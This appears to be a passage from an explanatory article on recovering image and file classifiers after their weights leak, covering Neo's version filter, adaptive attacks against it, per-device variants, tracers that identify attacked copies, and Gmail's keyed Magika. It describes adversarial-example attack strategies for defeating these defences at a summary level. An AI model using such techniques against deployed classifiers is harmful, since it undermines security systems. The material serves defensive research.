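An attacker with several leaked versions can build examples that fool all of them and so fit each one less closely. With seven CIFAR10 versions, the typical difference fell from 1.62 to 0.60, and the filter caught 81 percent of PGD examples. The researchers counted a model as recovered while no more than 20 percent of attacks succeeded. By that standard, it survived this many breaches on average:

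| Task | PGD | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ten kinds of object | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Seven types of skin cancer | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

Neo did better against the CW and EAD attacks because their adversarial examples fit the leaked model versions more closely, which makes them easier to detect. Most defences, by contrast, do worse as attacks get stronger.

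The researchers also adapted earlier methods that train a group of models to resist attacks on one another. The paper's introduction gives these methods an NBR below 1, but the detailed results range from 0.1 to 1.8, which is still far below Neo's.

The 20 percent limit is generous to the defender, since at that rate an attacker needs only about five attempts for one success. A service with a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, and someone would have to review or reject each one. In tests that allowed no false alarms, Neo could still recover from about four breaches. The filter also has to run every leaked version on every input, which after seven breaches raised the time per picture from 5 to 35 milliseconds for CIFAR10 and from 13 to 91 for ImageNet.

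### Attacks designed to defeat Neo

An attacker who knows about the filter can try to fit the leaked versions less closely. Varying the image at random during the search lowered the NBR by at most 1.0, and stopping before the leaked version reached full confidence lowered it by at most 0.8. Another attack moved away from the best point by the amount the filter allows. Fewer than 36 percent of its examples transferred, and 37 percent of those escaped the filter, which implies a success rate of about 13 percent.

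Attacks worked better when the attacker first altered the leaked versions. The attacker could delete some weights and retrain each version on the stolen 10 percent of the data, or try to remove the hidden data's influence and add new hidden data. The second method lowered the NBR by up to 1.7, to 5.4 for PGD on CIFAR10. On the skin cancer data, it made the attack less effective because the altered model became too different from the real one.

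These results are encouraging, but Neo's designers also designed the attacks. Shan and colleagues expect that someone could devise stronger ones, and note that attackers have broken many earlier defences after publication.

### What has to stay secret

Recovery can't begin until the owner notices the breach. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, a follow-up from the same university group, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) consider it realistic to assume that the owner will notice, because intrusion-detection software and file-access logs may reveal a theft. An owner might also notice the errors an attack causes and trace them back, but by then at least one attack has worked. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes detecting theft of a language model's weights by checking how the model produces its answers, as one tool among many, alongside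 encrypted backups and short-lived passwords.

An owner could also replace the model on a schedule and treat every retired version as leaked. This would limit how long an unnoticed theft stayed useful, but the filter would grow with every replacement.

The new version must stay secret too. Anyone who steals it has white-box access again and also gets all the earlier versions, because the filter keeps them on the same server.

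Neo also assumes that the owner keeps the training data and hidden data offline. The tests give the attacker the GAN, but not the particular groups of pictures the owner drew from it. Someone with the full training data could train many new versions with other hidden data and build examples that fool most of them. These examples would not fit any leaked version especially closely, so the filter might miss them. Shan and colleagues did not test this, but the Magika results suggest it could work. An intruder like the one at Hugging Face, who reached machines that process datasets, would therefore threaten Neo more than one who took only the weights.

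Neo was tested only against attackers who want a particular wrong answer. Its performance is unknown against attackers who would accept any wrong answer, which gives them many more ways to succeed. For example, a burglar only needs a camera to report something other than a person.

### Cameras and other edge devices

Neo was designed for a server. A camera with little computing power could hardly run seven old models alongside the current one. Many cameras also install updates late or never, so they keep running the leaked version without a filter.

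Faster updates wouldn't solve the problem because the company would have to send the new version and its filter to every camera, including the attacker's. The attacker could then extract both, as HiddenLayer did with Wyze's model. Neo could protect a second model on the company's server, but not the one on the device.

*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) instead gives each device its own variant of the network. In the paper's example, a company uses the same network in a bank's cameras and in a cheaper home range, so an attacker can practise on a home camera. The method adds a secret key to each copy, which includes a rule about the network's internal values, for example that $2x^2+3x+5$ must stay below 6. Training makes ordinary pictures obey the rule, so a picture that breaks it is suspicious. Because each device has a different rule, a violation may also show which device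 the attacker practised on. The additions increase computing time by 0.6 to 7 percent, which a camera could handle.

The protection varied by dataset. When the researchers built PGD examples on one copy and tried them on another, the second copy classified 98 percent of handwritten digits correctly. On CIFAR10 photographs, it got 42 or 61 percent right, depending on the network, and its detector flagged fewer than 2 percent of the examples. Like VeilNN's altered copies, these variants make an attack on other devices less reliable but don't prevent it.

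### Choosing the hidden data

Neo chooses its hidden data at random, but Ding and colleagues showed that a careful choice can reduce transfer. They analysed a linear classifier that separates two groups of points on a flat surface. Adding one hidden point to a group can tilt the dividing line, and the attacker can exploit only the area where the line misclassifies points.

Two lines tilted in opposite directions can have no such area in common, so no attack on one version works on the other. This requires the hidden points to be on opposite sides of the centre line, but two random points fall on the same side half the time. Later versions can't avoid all the earlier areas. In the paper's worked example, the largest share of attacks that transfers is zero for two versions, 17 percent for four and 37 percent for eight.

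Ding and colleagues trained 50 candidate versions of a neural network and built a sequence of eight from them. At each step, they attacked the remaining candidates using every version already in the sequence and added the candidate that resisted best. After seven CIFAR10 versions had leaked, attacks fooled the eighth 75.2 percent of the time. Adding Neo's filter cut this to 22.5 percent, so choosing hidden data carefully does not replace the filter. Training 50 candidates also took too much computation for the researchers to test the method on ImageNet.

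No work published since 2025 appears to have broken or extended Neo, but that is only weak evidence that it is robust. Neither Neo nor the later method covers language models. The filter compares the loss on one label from a fixed list, and a version for long written answers would need a different comparison. Running several leaked copies of a large language model beside the current one would also be very expensive.

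Another approach is to make a stolen model useless to the thief. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes AdaLoc, which locks a model so that it works properly only with a key, even after the owner updates the weights. The paper lists building adversarial examples among the abuses AdaLoc is meant to prevent. The lock could help if a thief took the weights from a server without the key, but a camera that runs the model on its own must also hold the key, so a thief who took the camera could get both.

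### Tracing an attack to one copy

If every customer has a slightly different copy of the model, an adversarial example may show which copy the attacker used. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) suggested this as a way to investigate attacks and discourage attackers. *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* (2023), by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, developed and tested a method for doing it.

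Every copy contains the same main classifier $C$ and its own small network, the tracer $T_i$. The copy's output is

$$M_i(x)=C(x)+\alpha\,T_i(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is small, at most 0.15 in the main tests, so the tracer rarely changes the answer on ordinary pictures. The researchers train the tracer to react strongly to tiny changes. An attacker looking for the easiest way to change the answer therefore tends to exploit the tracer, which leaves a pattern specific to that copy.

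To find the source, an investigator runs the adversarial example through every tracer and subtracts each tracer's score for the correct label from its score for the wrong label. If one tracer scores the wrong label 0.7 and the correct label −0.2, the difference is 0.9. If another scores them 0.1 and 0.2, the difference is −0.1. The copy whose tracer gives the largest difference is the likely source. With five copies and $\alpha$ at 0.15, this method identified the right copy between 90.2 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the task, network and attack.

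Two customers working together can build an example that fools both of their copies, which weakens the pattern. In one test, this cut accuracy from 98 to 50 percent. Giving each copy a different main classifier restored it to 97.5 percent, but the company has to train many classifiers instead of one.

Fang and colleagues assume that customers can only submit inputs and see labels. Someone who extracts the weights could separate the tracer from the main classifier and attack the classifier alone, so the method suits an online service better than a phone app or a Wyze camera. The basic method also provides only 90 distinct copies for a task with ten labels, too few for a mass-market product. Even a correct result identifies a copy rather than a person. For example, a burglar may have bought the camera second-hand.

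With the fingerprinting method in *IrisFP* (2026), an owner who suspects that a rival's online model is a stolen copy sends it a secret set of adversarial examples and counts how many of its answers match the expected ones. This can help prove theft, but it does not show which copy someone used to build an attack.

### Gmail's secret key and adversarial training

Google has deployed one form of recovery. Nasr and colleagues first showed that the problem was real by sending a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. They had altered the file to mislead Magika and removed its extension, because Gmail otherwise used the extension to choose a scanner.

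They then trained a private version of Magika that scrambles its input with a secret key. It divides the 1,536 bytes it reads into 16-byte blocks and applies one round of AES encryption to each. Full encryption uses at least ten rounds and would destroy the patterns the model needs. One round takes less than a microsecond per file and still makes a model trained with another key a poor substitute for the private one. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 percent of the time.

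Gmail now uses this defence. It is simpler than Neo because it needs no filter or old versions, but someone who stole the private weights and key could attack the model directly. The defence may also work better on file types than on photographs, because file types have very distinct patterns that survive some scrambling.

Adversarial training, by contrast, is meant to work even if the attacker has the current weights. The owner doesn't have to notice a theft or keep a replacement secret, so adversarial training can also protect a model on a camera or phone. Mądry and colleagues' hardened classifier still got nearly half of CIFAR10's pictures right when the attacker had full access to it, and later researchers have done better. Neo's versions scored 91.4 percent on ordinary pictures, about four points more than that classifier. Neo's filter caught 99.8 percent of PGD examples after one leak,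 but Neo offers no protection once the current version leaks.

Adversarial training also works only against changes of roughly the size used in training. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on Magika, attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded nearly every time. Training against changes of ten bytes lowered ordinary accuracy from 99 to 97 percent, and training against 15 bytes lowered it to below 90 percent. Google decided that this loss of accuracy was too large for a system that checks so many files.

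An owner can combine Neo with adversarial training, and Shan and colleagues expect Neo to run alongside other defences. A hospital that keeps its model on a server could use Neo to make a stolen version less useful and adversarial training to limit the damage before anyone notices the theft. A camera maker whose product is on sale can't rely on keeping a new version secret, so it would have to accept some loss of accuracy from adversarial training or move the important decisions to a server.
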